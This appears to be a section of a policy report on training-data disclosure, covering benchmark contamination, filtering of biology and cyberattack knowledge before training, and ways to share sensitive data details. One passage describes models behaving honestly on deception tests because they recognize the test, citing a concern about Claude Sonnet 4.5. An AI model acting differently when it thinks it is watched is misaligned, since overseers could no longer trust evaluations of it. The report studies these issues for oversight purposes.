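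They give two examples of misleading results. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's results on a set of programming-contest problems were free of contamination, but the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. The other example concerns hacking exercises that require breaking into a system to find a hidden answer. The research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 could "solve" broken exercises by producing answers it had memorized.

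In a test of dangerous knowledge or skill, overlap between the training data and the test questions usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but it can still mislead. If an old model scored 80% partly from memory and a new one scores 80% without having seen the questions, the new model is more capable even though the scores are equal.

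When training data overlaps with a behavioral test, a model can look safer than it is. For example, it may behave honestly on a deception test because it recognizes the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised a related concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

### Few companies report the overlap

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that the developers of nine of 30 leading models had published enough information about overlap between training and test data. Four had released their training data, and five, including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, had published their own analysis of the overlap. OpenAI was counted among the nine despite the programming-contest result, so published figures aren't always reliable.

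In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave no company the point for disclosing overlap, not even IBM. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer were among the 13 companies scored. The two studies applied different standards to different models, so the results don't prove that disclosure collapsed. The index covers overlap only for capability tests, so it doesn't measure whether companies check their risk tests for overlap.

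The problem has continued. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly released base models (models that haven't had the later training that shapes their behavior) could reproduce whole test questions and their answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking of models changed. This correction may understate a model's ability, since the model might have answered some of those questions anyway. In the example above, it would cut the score from 80% to 40%.

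Paraphrases, partial solutions and synthetic versions of test questions can remain in training data after developers delete exact copies, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, even though its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions raised accuracy on one reasoning test by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat.

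Olmo's developer releases its training data, so researchers could search it. Shen and colleagues conclude that checking a closed model's training data for test questions requires membership access, the same form of disclosure that the novelist needs.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by keeping their tests private or writing new questions. But Zhang and colleagues note that others have to trust the owner of a private test, and that new questions may end up in the next model's training data.

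### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A company can also use its training data as a safeguard, by removing hazardous material before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology. (Both lead authors also worked on the January 2026 access proposal.)

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model's training data was unfiltered, while automated filters had removed documents related to biological threats from the others' data. The researchers then tested the models with questions about harmless knowledge that serves as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

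| | Result for the filtered models |
|---|---|
| Documents removed by the strictest filter | 8.4% in the main stage of training, 9.4% in a shorter final stage |
| Cost of filtering | Less than 1% of the computing used in training |
| Threat-related biology, without seeing the answer choices together | About as good as random guessing |
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Worse than the unfiltered model |
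| General knowledge, common sense and reading | No observed loss |
| Attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text | Substantial resistance, more than ten times that of safeguards added after training |

On the original multiple-choice version of the test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

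The resistance to later training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and no defense in the study withstood every attack. The test also measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Larger models might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains in their training data, so the results may not fully apply to frontier models.

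By the time of the study, several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what it removed, how or how much it removed, or how it measured success.

### Moonshot's before-and-after comparison

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, published part of this information in October 2026. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more of the later stages of training. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

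| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the model still passed 81% of the tasks, which is high for a model intended for public download.

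This effect is much weaker than in the biology study, probably for two reasons. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the data from two later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot also kept general coding tasks, and skill at coding helps with hacking. It is hard to make a model that writes excellent software but can't spot a flaw in it, whereas a model can be good at chemistry without knowing much about a particular virus.

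Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from pushing hacking ability beyond what the best closed models already offered. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code. Maier takes that argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because it rests on an internal test.

Outsiders can test the released model through Moonshot's apps and programming interface, and the company promised to publish the weights by November 4. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had already measured the ability of the model's predecessor to turn known flaws into working attacks. But to confirm the 9.5-point drop, outsiders would also need the version trained without the data removal. For now Moonshot is the only source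 for the figure, although a company inventing a result would probably have chosen a more flattering one.

Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. This is a good idea because the comparison would show how much a filter achieved without revealing what the filter removed. A company that filters from the start would have to train a second model, which would be expensive. A smaller pair of models, like those in the biology study, might be an acceptable substitute.

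### How a full account could help the wrong people

Someone who wanted to build a weapon could use a complete list of removed documents as a reading list. A detailed account of the hazardous material left in the training data would show what the model probably learned, and publishing the exact filtering rules could help people get harmful material past them. Charnock and colleagues also worry that competitors could copy a company's methods of selecting data.

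A company that keeps everything secret can take credit for a data filter that barely works. Outsiders can test the finished model, but a low score might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refuses to answer, or that the test was poor. The difference between missing knowledge and refusal matters for an open-weight model, because someone can train away a refusal much more easily than they can restore the knowledge.

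Filtering also affects people who have no interest in weapons. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on filtering errors and cultural bias in content moderation. Speakers of a minority dialect might reasonably ask whether a filter for toxic text had removed ordinary conversation in their dialect.

Most of this conflict disappears when companies disclose less detail. The percentage of documents removed, the effect on test scores and the amount of train-test overlap would give an attacker almost no help. Some intermediate disclosures are harder to judge, such as an estimate of how much material on each dangerous topic got past the filter. That estimate would be very useful to evaluators but might also help an attacker, so companies should share it only in confidence.

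### Four ways to share the sensitive parts

| Arrangement | What frontier-risk advocates get | What harm-focused advocates get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator-only access | Officials can check filtering and overlap | Officials can check sources and privacy, if the law lets them | The public has to trust the regulator's skill and effort |
| Secure query rooms | Evaluators can search the data without taking a copy | The same, if auditors and rightsholders can use them | Costly, and somebody has to decide who gets in |
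| Confidentiality agreements | Experts can read detailed documents | Vetted auditors can too, but can't pass on what they find | The company may use them to suppress criticism |
| Published summaries | Amounts removed, overlap and test effects | Sources, licenses and broad composition | Readers can't verify them |

Regulator-only access suits hazardous material best. The EU's AI Office can already request documents on how a company filtered its data. But an understaffed regulator may never ask, and copyright holders such as novelists gain nothing unless officials look for copyright problems and act on what they find.

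Secure query rooms would help both groups most. Charnock and colleagues describe protections that other industries already use, including supervised rooms on company premises, background checks, expiring accounts, and logs of each visitor's activity. Evaluators could also work remotely through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that can run their checks without exposing the underlying data. Enclaves still need to become more efficient for very large computations, and current ones require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Companies could set up a supervised room now, although it is a less elegant solution.

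The same search system could look for a test question, a paper on a dangerous virus or a novel. If the company controlled access, it would probably admit an evaluator, who would correct a test score after finding a leaked question, but keep out a novelist, who might sue after finding a copied book. It could then claim that independent experts had inspected its data, although nobody had checked for copyright or consent problems. It would be fairer to harm-focused advocates if an independent body ran the system and decided who could search for what.

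Confidentiality agreements are cheaper and easier to arrange, and they work well when an expert needs to read a description of a filter. They should cover hazardous details and genuine trade secrets, but not the expert's conclusions. An evaluator who finds that a filter failed must be free to say so publicly. None of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied promised outside evaluators that freedom.

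Published summaries require the fewest new procedures, because a company could add the overlap between its training data and each test, the share of data it removed and the measured effect to the system card it already publishes. Moonshot's comparison shows that even a developer of open-weight models can disclose one of these figures. If an evaluator with access to the data confirmed the figures, readers would have reason to believe them without seeing any hazardous documents.
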